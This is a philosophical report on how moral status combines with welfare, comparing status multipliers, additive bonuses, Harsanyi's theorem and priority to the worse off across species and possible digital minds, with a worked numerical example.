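# How moral status combines with welfare: multipliers, priority to the worse off, and lexical thresholds

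## Welfare, moral status and what a combining rule must settle

Philosophers use "moral status" to mean how much a being counts morally compared with others. Most people think that a mouse counts for something and that a person counts for more. This could mean that a person has more to gain and lose than a mouse does, or that a person's gains and losses matter more even when they are the same size as the mouse's. Philosophers who hold the second view need a rule for combining the size of a benefit with the status of whoever receives it. They have proposed several such rules, which differ most when a great many beings of low status stand to gain a little and a few beings of high status stand to gain a lot.

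People already face such choices when they weigh their own interests against those of farmed fish or insects. These choices may become more common. Fischer and Sebo (2023) point out in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* that the future could contain far more non-biological minds than biological ones, much as there are now far more invertebrates than vertebrates.

### Four concepts to keep apart

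Welfare, written *w*, is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. Hedonists identify welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists with getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists with having certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge. A combining rule can work with any of these theories, as long as welfare comes in amounts.

Capacity for welfare is the range between the best and the worst welfare that a being can have. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes capacity from actual welfare using the example of a pig in a gestation crate. Her actual welfare is very low and will stay low, but her capacity is much higher, which is why the crate is a tragedy for her. The report limits capacity to the normal variation of a species, so the mere possibility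 of engineering a pig with godlike pleasures doesn't increase the capacity of ordinary pigs. Capacity must also be kept separate from what is at stake in a given choice, because the calculation uses the gain from an option, and a being with an enormous range may have almost nothing to gain.

Moral standing is a yes-or-no matter. A being has it if it counts morally in its own right, however little. A coffee mug lacks it, so someone who smashes one may wrong the owner but not the mug. Philosophers usually ground standing in sentience (here, the ability to feel pleasure or pain) or in agency (having preferences and acting on them), and they dispute whether agency is enough by itself. Shelly Kagan thinks it is, and would grant standing to a purposeful computer that felt nothing. Brouwer and van der Deijl (*All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, 2020) reply that a purely behavioural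 notion of agency would also give thermostats standing.

Moral status, written *s*, is how much each unit of a being's welfare counts, given that the being has standing. By convention, an ordinary adult human has *s* = 1, and a being whose welfare counted half as much per unit would have *s* = 0.5. The notation allows values of *s* above 1.

Philosophers use "moral status" in different ways, which causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* and the bioethics textbook chapter *Moral Status* both use the term for what this report calls standing. Many philosophers take status to include protections as well as weight, above all a strong presumption against killing a being even for a larger total benefit. One could hold that persons have such rights and mice do not, and still count equal pains equally. The textbook chapter defends a similar position,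 on which comparable interests count the same but some beings have rights that block trade-offs. Combining rules, as this report uses the term, concern only the value of outcomes, so they leave open which ways of bringing about an outcome are permissible.

### A person or a mouse

Suppose a rescuer can save a person or a mouse from drowning, but not both. Nearly everyone would save the person. Unitarians and defenders of hierarchy disagree about why that is right.

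Unitarianism is the view that all beings with moral standing have the same moral status. Its best-known defender is Peter Singer, who argues in *All Animals Are Equal* that like interests should get equal weight, whichever being has them. A unitarian can still favour the person over the mouse without assigning them different statuses. The person stands to lose decades of relationships, knowledge and projects, so much more welfare is at stake for the person than for the mouse.

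Hierarchy is the view that moral status differs between beings with standing. Kagan defends it in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book on the subject. He agrees that a person has more welfare at stake than an animal, and adds that each unit of the person's welfare counts for more. His abstract argument is that the features underlying moral standing come in degrees, and that without some special explanation, we should expect beings that have them to a greater extent or in a more developed form to count for more. Kagan calls the way people now treat animals a moral horror, and does not offer hierarchy as a defence of it. He thinks animals count for less than people, but for far more than people generally acknowledge.

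So the drowning case cannot show which of the two views is right, since both favour saving the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues more generally that a stronger reason to save a human than a rabbit is not itself evidence that the human has higher status, because the human may benefit much more from the rescue. A parent's special reason to save her own child is also not evidence that her child has higher status than other children.

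A case in which the same amount of welfare is at stake on both sides would separate the views. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that Kagan considers an animal and a person who each need help and would gain equally from it, and that he is inclined to help the person. They respond with a case in which a villain forces someone to distribute a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately afterwards. They ask why it should matter that the human can appreciate fine art. The two cases prompt opposing intuitions, and neither intuition seems strong enough to settle the matter. Equal stakes are also hard to imagine, since someone who tries to picture a person and a mouse in the same pain may still picture the person's as worse.

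A related mistake is to count one fact twice. Hierarchy theorists base higher status on mental abilities (self-awareness, planning, emotional depth) that are largely the same abilities that let a being have more welfare. If a person's foresight makes her loss larger, the extra loss should be counted in *w*. A hierarchy theorist who also raises *s* because of her foresight needs a separate reason.

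### What a rule has to settle

Someone who accepts that moral status differs between beings still has to say how it combines with welfare. A unitarian faces part of the same task, since giving all beings equal status does not settle how to add up their benefits. Any proposal has to answer three questions.

1. *Is there a finite exchange rate between beings of different status?* If there is, some number of low-status beings must gain for their gains to equal one high-status being's gain. Call this the break-even number. If there is not, no number of mice will do. The Rethink Priorities report quotes the philosopher Jean Kazez, who is suspicious of exchange rates altogether. There are valuable capacities in a chimpanzee's life that never appear in a squirrel's, however many squirrels one adds, so Kazez thinks a rescuer might coherently save one chimpanzee and leave a boatload of squirrels.

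2. *Does the rate depend on how well off the beings are?* Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Among humans that is a familiar idea. Across kinds it becomes awkward, because a contented mouse may have less welfare than a miserable person, and it is not obvious that the mouse is therefore the one with the stronger claim. Kagan builds his main argument for hierarchy, the argument from distribution, on this awkwardness.

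3. *Does the rate depend on how many beings there are?* It might seem that if one small gain has some value, a thousand such gains have a thousand times as much. The Rethink Priorities report raises a doubt with silkworms. Suppose a silkworm's capacity for pleasure and pain is one thousandth of a pig's. It does not follow that a thousand blissful silkworms are worth one blissful pig, because tiny pleasures may never add up to a large one.

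These questions are separate, so philosophers can combine different answers to them. The simplest hierarchical formula Kagan discusses multiplies welfare by a number for status. This gives a finite rate that doesn't depend on how well off the beings are or how many there are. Someone might accept a finite rate between a person and a dog but deny that one exists between a person and an ant.

### One example to run through every rule

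Suppose an agent can help either one sophisticated being or *n* simple beings.

| | Status *s* | Welfare if not helped | Welfare if helped | Gain per being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sophisticated being | 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Each of *n* simple beings | 0.01 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The welfare and status figures are illustrative, not measured, and the simple beings do not represent mice, shrimp or any particular AI system. The table also does not show capacity for welfare, so 5 need not be the highest welfare a simple being can have.

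The simplest rule adds up welfare without regard to status. Helping the sophisticated being adds 100 − 50 = 50 units, and helping the simple beings adds *n* × (5 − 4) = *n* units. Under this rule, the agent should help the simple beings if there are more than 50 of them and the sophisticated being if there are fewer. The two options are equally good when *n* = 50.

This is the calculation of a unitarian who simply adds up welfare. It answers the three questions by giving a finite exchange rate that depends on neither the starting levels (50 and 4) nor the size of the crowd. The sum counts a unit of welfare equally whoever receives it, so it takes fifty simple beings to balance one sophisticated being only because each simple being gains a fiftieth as much. The calculation has not yet used the 1 and the 0.01 in the status column.

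A hierarchy theorist will think 50 is too low, because it doesn't discount the simple beings' welfare. Someone who gives priority to the worse off, and measures "worse off" by absolute welfare, will think 50 is too high, because the simple beings start at 4.

### What the example takes for granted

The table makes a large assumption by putting both kinds of being on one welfare scale, since nobody currently knows how to construct one. Browning's *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons* describes a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for ten lungfish or a heated rock for one lion. Welfare scientists can track how each animal is doing relative to its own best and worst, but they have no formula for converting lungfish units into lion units, as there is for converting Celsius into Fahrenheit.

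Behaviour and physiology can be interpreted in more than one way. If the lion reacts strongly and the lungfish hardly at all, the lion may be feeling more, or it may just be more expressive. To compare them, researchers assume either that the two animals have similar ranges of experience or that they respond similarly to the same experience. Shared anatomy and evolutionary history give some support to such assumptions for close relatives, and less for more distantly related animals.

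General reasoning about intelligence doesn't fill the gap either. Singer suggests that a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse would, because the human remembers and anticipates. The Rethink Priorities report, which quotes him, gives reasons why lower intelligence could make suffering worse. A person at the doctor's knows why the procedure hurts and that it will end, while a dog at the vet knows neither. Less intelligent animals may also need stronger pain signals to learn the same lesson.

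Measuring every being's welfare on a scale from −1 to 1, from its own worst possible state to its own best, assumes that everyone's range is equally wide. As Fischer and Sebo explain, that is part of what is in question. They expect comparisons across substrates, such as between a carbon-based animal and a silicon-based AI system, to be even harder than comparisons among animals, which share more physical and evolutionary common ground. But they are cautiously optimistic that some comparisons will be workable.

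Singer replies to these worries that precision is not essential, since people would have to change their treatment of animals radically even if they acted only where the animals clearly had far more at stake. That seems right for such cases, but it helps less with a break-even number, which moves in direct proportion to any error in the scale. If the simple beings' units were really worth a tenth of what the table assumes, each would gain 0.1 and the plain sum would break even at 500. Multiplying their welfare by a status of one tenth instead would also give 500, even though the first change corrects a measurement and the second expresses a moral view. Browning accordingly separates the empirical problem of comparing welfare from the moral problem of weighting it.

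The example also assumes that the *n* individuals can be counted. This is mostly straightforward with animals but may not be with AI systems. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that hardware and software can each serve many roles, which makes it hard to say where one moral patient stops and another begins. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts how long after the first digital mind the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. Answering requires measuring each mind's capacity and aggregating the measures, and the report acknowledges rival ways to define individual capacity.

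A being with modest welfare at each moment can accumulate a great deal of it over a long life, so the figures in the table are best read as welfare over the same length of time for everyone.

Finally, unless a variant states otherwise, the population is fixed, so the same beings exist whichever option the agent picks. Utilitarians disagree about what to do when a choice changes who exists. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, distinguishes the "total" view, which counts the welfare of beings that the choice would create, from the "prior existence" view, which counts only beings who exist or will exist regardless. Singer observes that if it is good to create happy lives and all happy beings count alike, there is a case for replacing almost all humans with a much larger number of small happy animals. The two views agree about the example when the population is fixed, so a difference in the break-even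 number reflects the combining rule and not a disagreement about creating new beings.

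## Multiplying welfare by a constant for moral status

The simplest way to bring in the status column is to multiply by it. Each being has a fixed number *s*, its status multiplier, and the value *V* of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare after the multiplication:

*V* = Σ *s* × *w*

Kagan discusses this formula in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* calls the product *s* × *w* "status-adjusted welfare". It restricts *s* to between 0 and 1, where 0 means no moral standing and 1 is the highest status, though the formula also allows multipliers above 1. Unitarians can use the formula too, by giving every being with standing the same *s*, which reduces it to the plain sum of welfare.

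In the running example, helping the sophisticated being adds 1 × 50 = 50 to *V*, and helping the simple beings adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for each of them. So it takes 5,000 simple beings to balance the sophisticated one, where the plain sum needed only 50. Writing H for the high-status being and L for a low-status one, the general formula is:

break-even number = (s_H × gain_H) / (s_L × gain_L)

This is the ratio of the statuses (here 100) times the ratio of the gains (here 50). Unitarians already use the ratio of gains, and hierarchy theorists add the ratio of statuses. Statuses matter only relative to each other, so doubling everyone's *s* would not change any verdict.

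Nobody has a good way to find the ratio. Kagan describes his theory as a sketch, and the Rethink Priorities report notes that the few estimates of comparative status vary widely. The break-even number varies just as widely, from 500 if the simple beings' status is 0.1 to 50,000 if it is 0.001.

### What a constant multiplier implies

As long as a low-status being has some status and something to gain, a finite number of such beings will outweigh any high-status being. Lowering *s* to one in a million raises the break-even number to 50 million but doesn't remove it. This is a problem for anyone who shares Kazez's thought that no boatload of squirrels need outweigh a chimpanzee, because enough squirrels will outweigh the chimpanzee however small *s* is, unless it is zero. But if *s* is zero, torturing squirrels for no reason doesn't make the outcome any worse.

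The break-even formula doesn't include the starting levels, 50 and 4, so the answer would still be 5,000 if the simple beings were in misery and rose from −40 to −39, or if the sophisticated being were already flourishing and rose from 950 to 1,000.

The multiplier also discounts pain and pleasure equally. Suppose a simple being could suffer agony with a welfare value of −50. With *s* = 0.01, this agony would subtract 0.5 from *V*, so an agent should let it happen to spare a person a discomfort of 0.6. Many people who would discount a mouse's pleasure would object to this. They could use two multipliers, say 0.01 when welfare is positive and 1 when it is negative. But then the multiplier changes at the point where a life goes from bad to good, so they would have to say where that point lies for a mouse or a fish. With a single multiplier, they don't have to locate this point as long as the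 population is fixed.

The multiplier could also vary by the kind of interest. James Rachels, quoted in the Rethink Priorities report, thought that there is no such thing as moral standing in general. On his view, a sentient being has standing with respect to torture, a self-conscious being with respect to humiliation, and an autonomous being with respect to coercion. Someone who took this approach might give full weight to an animal's pain and very little to its interest in making its own choices. Kagan accepts that a single scale of status may be too simple, but thinks it is justified for now. That seems reasonable for a first pass, although a single scale is least convincing for pain, because the abilities that set people apart seem least relevant there.

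### Adding a bonus instead

A theorist who wants status to matter could add instead of multiplying. On an additive rule, a unit of welfare counts the same in everyone, but each being also contributes a fixed amount *b* by being alive, and *b* is larger for beings of higher status:

*V* = Σ (*w* + *b*)

Let *b* be 500 for the sophisticated being and 5 for each simple one. If the agent helps the sophisticated being, the total is (100 + 500) + *n*(4 + 5). If the agent helps the simple beings, it is (50 + 500) + *n*(5 + 5). The difference is 50 − *n*, so the break-even number is 50, as it was for the unitarian. Bonuses of any size would cancel, because the same beings are alive either way.

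The added terms no longer cancel when lives are at stake. Suppose an agent can save either the sophisticated being, who would live on at a welfare of 50, or *n* simple beings, who would live on at 4 for the same length of time, and suppose the dead contribute nothing. The two options are equally good when *n* is 50/4 = 12.5 under the plain sum, 550/9, or about 61, under the additive rule, and 50/0.04 = 1,250 under the multiplier.

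So an additive theorist can agree with the unitarian about how bad any pain is but disagree about how bad many deaths are. This may be close to what some people believe when they say that an animal's suffering matters as much as a person's but its life doesn't. But the rule has the awkward implication that creating a sophisticated being with a welfare of −100 and leaving it in misery would be an improvement, because the being would still contribute 400. A defender might restrict the bonus to lives worth living, but would then need to explain why the value of a person's existence disappears when their welfare is negative.

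The additive rule never makes anyone's welfare count for more per unit, so it is also not a hierarchy of status as this report defines it. Someone who thinks a person's headache matters more than a mouse's equally bad headache needs the multiplier or a similar rule.

### Equal toothaches and stubbed toes

Kagan holds this view and defends it in *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, a chapter of his book. In one of his cases, which echoes an earlier argument of Kazez's, a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches. Kagan judges that relieving the human's pain is more important.

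Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees that it is more important to relieve the human, but denies that this supports hierarchy. A toothache interferes with making friends, learning and self-expression, which people can do in ways that mice can't, so the human may have more welfare at stake even if the pains are equal. To remove this difference, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The human was doing nothing in particular, neither of them saw it coming, and both forget the pain as soon as it passes. Lloyd is inclined to think that the two pains matter equally, and that if the dog's were slightly worse it should take priority. A multiplier of 0.1 for dogs would imply that the dog's pain had to be more than ten times worse to take priority.

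Lloyd points out that a hierarchy theorist could accept his verdict by making status matter only for serious harms. One formula he suggests puts the badness of a harm at (1 + ε)^(*mh*), where *h* is the amount of pain, *m* is proportional to the victim's status and ε is a small positive number. Let ε be 0.01, and let *m* be 10 for a human and 1 for a dog. A pain of 1 is then nearly as bad for the dog as for the human, with a badness of about 1.01 for the dog and 1.10 for the human. A pain of 100 has a badness of about 2.7 for the dog and 21,000 for the human.

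This doesn't work as well as it first appears to. The formula assigns a badness of 1 to a harm of zero, and most of the apparent equality comes from that constant. If we subtract it, as we presumably should, the stubbed toes have a badness of 0.105 and 0.010, and the human's is again about ten times worse. A sharp threshold of severity would avoid the problem, but Lloyd himself considers that version more ad hoc.

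Singer's unitarian position rests on a general claim about pain rather than a reaction to any single case. Brouwer and van der Deijl quote his slogan, "Pain is pain", and his more careful statement that how bad a pain is depends on its intensity and duration. He doesn't include the sufferer's species or intelligence, and a unitarian will ask why either should matter. Lloyd suspects that even people drawn to hierarchy will be less comfortable letting cognitive abilities affect how bad a harm is than letting its duration do so.

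Unitarians also have reasons to distrust the intuition that the human's pain matters more. Lloyd finds it harder to imagine being a dog than being another person, and thinks this more likely reflects a limit on his empathy than a fact about the dog's pain. He cites a study of Italian veterinary students that linked an instrumental view of animals to lower empathy for them, although it is unclear which causes which. People also have a self-interested reason to favor the intuition, since they would have to change much of how they live if animals counted equally. A hierarchy theorist can try to correct for these biases by assigning animals a higher moral status, but will probably rely on the same intuitions to decide how much higher.

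Lloyd also thinks that people's intuitions support a hierarchy of rights more robustly than a hierarchy in the value of outcomes. Many people would refuse to kill one healthy human for organs that could save five others, but would allow killing a rabbit to save five other rabbits in the same way. One rule that fits these intuitions is that inflicting a harm of *h* is wrong unless it produces a benefit of at least *m* × *h*, where *m* rises with the victim's status. Here *m* is also a constant multiplier, but the rule only restricts what an agent may do to a victim, so it gives no reason to relieve a person's toothache before a rabbit's.

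Another difficulty is that a judgement about equal stakes shows only which multiplier is lower, not how much lower. Someone who shares Kagan's reaction to the toothaches can conclude that the mouse's *s* is below the human's, but it could be 0.9 or 0.0001. To get a number, they would have to judge how much worse the mouse's toothache must be before it takes priority. I doubt many people have a stable answer to that.

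### Counting the same abilities twice

Suppose one being has 100 times the relevant mental abilities of another, and therefore has 100 times as much welfare at stake. The unitarian's break-even number is 100. If the same abilities also give it 100 times the status, the break-even number becomes 100 × 100 = 10,000. When both stakes and status rise in proportion to ability, the multiplier squares the unitarian's break-even number.

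Squaring could give the correct exchange rate, 10,000, but the second factor of 100 needs its own justification. One proposal is that a greater capacity for welfare directly raises a being's status. According to the Rethink Priorities report, it is unclear why a life should gain extra value just because it was already more valuable. The report favors a different reading of Kagan and of Peter Vallentyne, another philosopher who holds that status comes in degrees. On that reading, status depends on various abilities, many of which also happen to affect capacity for welfare.

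This reading helps less than it might seem to, because largely the same abilities raise both *s* and *w*. Brouwer and van der Deijl argue that the hierarchy theorist counts these abilities twice when they increase what a being has at stake. In the villain case they don't, since two beings face the same forgettable pain, and in such cases, they argue, it is hard to see why the abilities matter at all.

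A hierarchy theorist can answer that status and capacity for welfare rest on different features. Perhaps the ability to evaluate norms and govern oneself raises status without adding to welfare. If welfare is only pleasure and pain, a being could be much better than another at moral reasoning without having more welfare at stake, and the multiplier would then reflect something not already included in welfare. If friendship, knowledge and achievement are themselves parts of welfare, fewer abilities could raise status without also adding to capacity for welfare.

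A hierarchy theorist can answer the charge of double counting by basing status on features that don't affect how well a being's life goes, but this invites the objection that status is arbitrary. Critics of hierarchy find it puzzling that such features should determine how much the being's pain matters. The theorist might reply that a difference in status isn't arbitrary if nothing else can explain why people aren't obliged to devote most of their resources to mice. But a critic can say that this fits the theory to whatever allocation people already find comfortable, and that there may be other reasons not to spend everything on mice, such as not knowing how to help them.

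I think the double-counting objection succeeds against any multiplier justified only by how much richer a person's life is. It doesn't refute hierarchy in general, because a theorist can avoid it by basing status on separate features, though it is then harder to explain why those features matter.

### Low status or little welfare

It is also hard to tell from someone's choices whether they use a status multiplier at all. Suppose a person always trades off the two kinds of being at 5,000 to 1. As before, the sophisticated being has a status of 1 and gains 50. Each row below gives a possible explanation of this ratio.

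| Status of a simple being | Gain per simple being | Status × gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

The person in the first row is a unitarian who thinks simple beings feel very little. The person in the third row is a hierarchy theorist who thinks they feel a hundred times as much as the unitarian does, but that their welfare counts for a hundredth as much. The two would make the same choice in every trade-off. More generally, multiplying a being's welfare figures by any positive number and dividing its status by the same number leaves *V* unchanged.

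New evidence about welfare would reveal the difference. If scientists established that each simple being gains 1 unit, the unitarian in the first row would have to lower the break-even number from 5,000 to 50, but the hierarchy theorist in the third row would leave it at 5,000.

In practice, a multiplier for moral status can also lead people to discount twice. Suppose a donor feels that 5,000 shrimp are worth one person. The donor takes this as an estimate of how little shrimp feel, then divides each shrimp's value by 100 for its lower status, and concludes that 500,000 shrimp are worth one person. If the original intuition already reflected the shrimp's lower status, that number is 100 times too high.

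Some methods of measuring welfare have this problem built in. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) describes the person trade-off method, a version of which health economists use. The method assigns an outcome a value of 1/*n* if giving it to *n* people is as good as giving one person some standard good outcome. It assumes that moral value is the sum of well-being. If someone trades at 5,000 to 1, the method would put each simple being's gain at 50/5,000 = 0.01, as in the unitarian's row of the table, even if that person were the hierarchy theorist from the third row.

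Separating moral status from welfare requires a measure of welfare that doesn't use moral trade-offs between beings. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss one that counts the smallest differences in pleasure a being can notice and treats each as the same amount of welfare. Another infers welfare from a physical quantity, such as the rate at which neurons fire. Both measures assume hedonism. They also assume something about how much welfare one noticeable difference or one unit of firing represents in different beings, but that assumption doesn't require judging whose welfare matters more.

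### What Harsanyi's theorem fixes and leaves open

So far we have assumed that the right rule is some kind of sum. The best-known argument for this comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), he derived a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about risk that contain neither sums nor weights.

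The argument has two premises. The first is that expected utility theory applies both to what is good for each individual and to what is good overall. This means that one can assign numbers, called utilities, to outcomes so that a gamble's utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If a being's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and its best has a utility of 1, an outcome with a utility of 0.3 is as good for that being as a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. The second premise, Ex-Ante Pareto, is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

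Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people who like different fruit, but it works equally well for a person and a mouse. Let the outcome in which both get their best have moral value 1, and the outcome in which both get their worst have moral value 0. Let α be the moral value of the outcome in which the person gets the best and the mouse the worst, and β the moral value of the reverse. We want to find the moral value of an outcome X in which the person has utility *p* and the mouse has utility *m*.

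1. Compare two gambles. The first gives a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance that both get their worst. The second gives a 50% chance that the person has *p* while the mouse gets its worst, and a 50% chance that the mouse has *m* while the person gets the worst. Each of them faces the same odds in both gambles, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the gambles are equally good.

2. Take the outcome in which the person has *p* and the mouse gets its worst. For the person, this is as good as a chance *p* of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and the mouse is unaffected. Its moral value is therefore *p* × α. By the same reasoning, the outcome in which only the mouse does better than its worst has a moral value of *m* × β.

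3. The first gamble is worth half the value of X, and the second is worth half of *p*α + *m*β. Since the two gambles are equally good, the value of X is α*p* + β*m*.

So moral value is a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in reading the theorem as being about what is good for an individual, not what the individual prefers. The mouse therefore doesn't need to have preferences about gambles, as long as some prospects are better for it than others.

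The theorem doesn't determine α and β. Suppose α is 0.99 and β is 0.01. A hierarchy theorist can say that the two beings have equally wide ranges of welfare and that the person has 99 times the status, while a unitarian can say that they have the same status and that the person's range is 99 times as wide. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can always build the weights into the units of utility, which turns the weighted sum into a plain sum. This is the same problem as in the previous table, and economists have run into it repeatedly. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), the theorem could guarantee equal weights only if the scale of utilities had some meaning of its own. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces the freedom in the weights to the many valid choices of a common unit.

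The weights in the theorem are also not quite the same as status multipliers. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) argues that they are dimensional constants rather than pure numbers. A shipping company can't add a parcel's length to its weight, but it can set a rate per metre and a rate per kilogram and add the charges, without implying that a metre is bigger than a kilogram. Similarly, β converts the mouse's utility into moral value without requiring any comparison between the mouse's welfare and the person's. A status multiplier of 0.01 does require one, because it presupposes that one unit of welfare is the same amount in both.

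Unitarians can get equal weights by adding a third premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with the rest of the theorem, it implies that everyone's utilities belong on one scale and count equally. Suppose a person's welfare is 10 and a mouse's is 5. If the mouse has a status of 0.01, swapping their welfare levels lowers *V* from 10.05 to 5.10. A hierarchy theorist therefore has to reject the principle between persons and mice, though not among persons. Harsanyi's two premises don't require the hierarchy theorist to accept it, so a unitarian who appeals to the theorem against hierarchy is relying on Impartiality, which is the point in dispute.

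Some people reject Harsanyi's premises. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, cites an objection from the economist Peter Diamond. If only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to one of them, but the premises imply that the coin toss is no better. Mononen shows that relaxing the premises to allow for this often makes it possible to recover both the utilities and the weights from a judge's choices.

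Mononen imagines a judge who gives some extra weight to whoever is worst off. When Bob's welfare rises past Ann's, the extra weight moves from Bob to Ann, and the rate at which the judge trades Bob's welfare against Ann's suddenly changes. An observer can infer that the judge regards them as equally well off at that point. A judge who only adds up welfare never changes rates, so an observer can't find the point this way. The method would help compare the person and the mouse only if one knew that the judge was comparing their unadjusted welfare. A judge who ranked them by status-adjusted welfare would change rates where the products *s* × *w* were equal, and an observer would still not know how to split each product into status and welfare.

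The theorem also leaves open how utility relates to welfare. Mongin (1994) agrees with Broome that the theorem helps in understanding utilitarianism but doesn't establish it. The main reason for caution, which Amartya Sen raised, is that the theorem adds up utilities, and utility need not rise in proportion to welfare. If it does, the result is a weighted sum of welfare, as in the multiplier rule. If each further unit of welfare adds less utility than the one before, Harsanyi's premises still hold, but a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with little welfare.

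## Giving priority to the worse off when beings differ in status

Arneson (2014) defines priority as the claim that a benefit to a person is morally more valuable the worse off that person would be without it. Under prioritarianism, the view built on this claim, a person's priority depends only on how low their own level of welfare is, whereas under egalitarianism it matters how that level compares with other people's. The two views often have the same implications. For example, both imply that it is an improvement if a well-off person loses some welfare and someone worse off gains exactly as much without overtaking them.

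A prioritarian puts each being's welfare through a priority function *f* and then adds up the results:

*V* = Σ *f*(*w*)

The function always rises with welfare, but it is concave, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. If the function is the square root, for example, raising welfare from 0 to 1 adds 1 to *V*, while raising it from 99 to 100 adds only about 0.05.

In the running example, helping the sophisticated being adds √100 − √50 = 2.93, and helping each simple being adds √5 − √4 = 0.236. The break-even number is therefore about 12.4, down from 50 under the plain sum. Status plays no part in this calculation yet, and the number falls because the simple beings start at 4 and the sophisticated being at 50.

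The square root also roughly matches how much priority some people say the worse off should get. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,068 UK adults on how important an extra unit of utility is at each starting level. Their answers fit a function in which a unit's importance is proportional to 1/*U*^0.48, where *U* is the starting level. For the square root, the exponent would be 0.5. On either function, a unit is about twice as important at level 1 as at level 4. The survey was about people, so we can't infer that the respondents would apply the same function to mice.

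### The argument from distribution

Kagan's main argument for hierarchy, which builds on earlier work by Jeff McMahan and Peter Vallentyne, starts from what happens when a unitarian applies such a principle to animals.

1. Animals typically have much less welfare than people, even when their lives are good for animals of their kind.
2. It matters how welfare is distributed, and not only how much of it there is.
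3. If animals and people have the same moral status, the same distributive principles apply to both in the same way.
4. A unitarian must therefore regard the gap between mice and people as a serious moral problem, and favor the mice.
5. This is absurd, so unitarianism is false.

Unitarians can't easily give up the first premise, because they rely on it to explain why a rescuer should save a drowning person rather than a drowning mouse.

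Kagan thinks the argument works with any of four distributive principles. Crummett (2021) illustrates them in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* with Kagan's example of a society in which men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off. Egalitarians object to the gap itself. Sufficientarians think everyone should reach a decent baseline, and object if the women are below it. Prioritarians think a benefit does more good when it goes to the women. Desert theorists think welfare should match what people deserve, and the women are no less deserving than the men. If mice have the same status as people, each principle seems to apply to mice too.

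In the running example, suppose a simple being at welfare level 4 is thriving for its kind, a sophisticated being at 50 is struggling for its kind, and an agent can give one unit of welfare to either. With the square root, the unit adds 0.236 for the simple being and 0.070 for the sophisticated one. A unitarian prioritarian must therefore hold that the unit matters 3.4 times as much if it goes to the thriving being than if it goes to the struggling one.

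It is less clear what exactly is supposed to be absurd. In some passages, Kagan objects that unitarians would have to shift resources from people to mice, snakes and frogs, for instance by leaving expensive cheeses around for the mice. Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that this doesn't follow. Suppose $10 can buy either a malaria net for a person or a cheese for a mouse. The mouse may be worse off, but the net may do so much more good that a prioritarian should still buy it. In the running example, too, a prioritarian should help the sophisticated being rather than the twelve simple beings, even though each of them starts with far less welfare.

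Brouwer and van der Deijl add that the worst-off humans may be worse off than any mouse, for the reason Singer gives about memory and anticipation. It is also hard to know how to help a mouse, and giving it cheese might disturb its habitat. These replies work well for prioritarians, and Brouwer and van der Deijl think egalitarians who also value total welfare can make similar ones, but they doubt that sufficientarians can.

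Crummett accepts that the practical conclusion doesn't follow, but thinks Kagan has a better version of the argument. Kagan also finds it "impossible to take seriously" the idea that it is objectionable in itself for mice to be worse off than people. This version concerns cases in which the mouse and the person would gain equally, so pointing out that people usually gain more doesn't answer it.

### What a unitarian can say

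A unitarian could avoid the conclusion about mice by rejecting all distributive principles and simply adding up welfare. But it would then make no difference whether a unit of welfare went to a miserable person or a flourishing one, which is a lot to accept to avoid that conclusion.

A unitarian might instead accept the conclusion that if a mouse and a person would gain equally, the mouse has the stronger claim, and say that people find this absurd because they are used to neglecting animals. Kagan is in a weak position to dismiss this reply, since he also thinks that people greatly underrate animals. The philosopher Nils Holtug has argued that equality and priority extend to animals.

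A unitarian could also deny the first premise. The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that species don't differ in their capacity for welfare, so a mouse whose life goes as well as a mouse's life can go is no worse off than a person whose life goes as well as a person's can. This removes the inequality, but it also removes the usual unitarian explanation for saving the person in the drowning case. Unitarians would need another reason, such as the number of years each would lose.

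A less drastic option, associated with Vallentyne, is to keep the differences in welfare but judge how badly off a being is relative to its capacity for welfare. Suppose simple beings can reach a welfare level of at most 5 and sophisticated beings at most 200. A simple being at 4 is then at 80% of its maximum and a sophisticated being at 50 is at 25%, so the sophisticated being counts as worse off. This fits the thought that a contented mouse is not unfortunate.

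But on a relative measure, someone can become better or worse off without any change in their welfare. If a drug doubled the sophisticated being's maximum welfare but left its actual welfare at 50, the being would fall from 25% to 12.5% of its maximum and gain a stronger claim to help. If an injury cut its maximum to 50, it would count as perfectly well off, even though most people would think that losing the ability to have a richer life gives someone a stronger claim to help.

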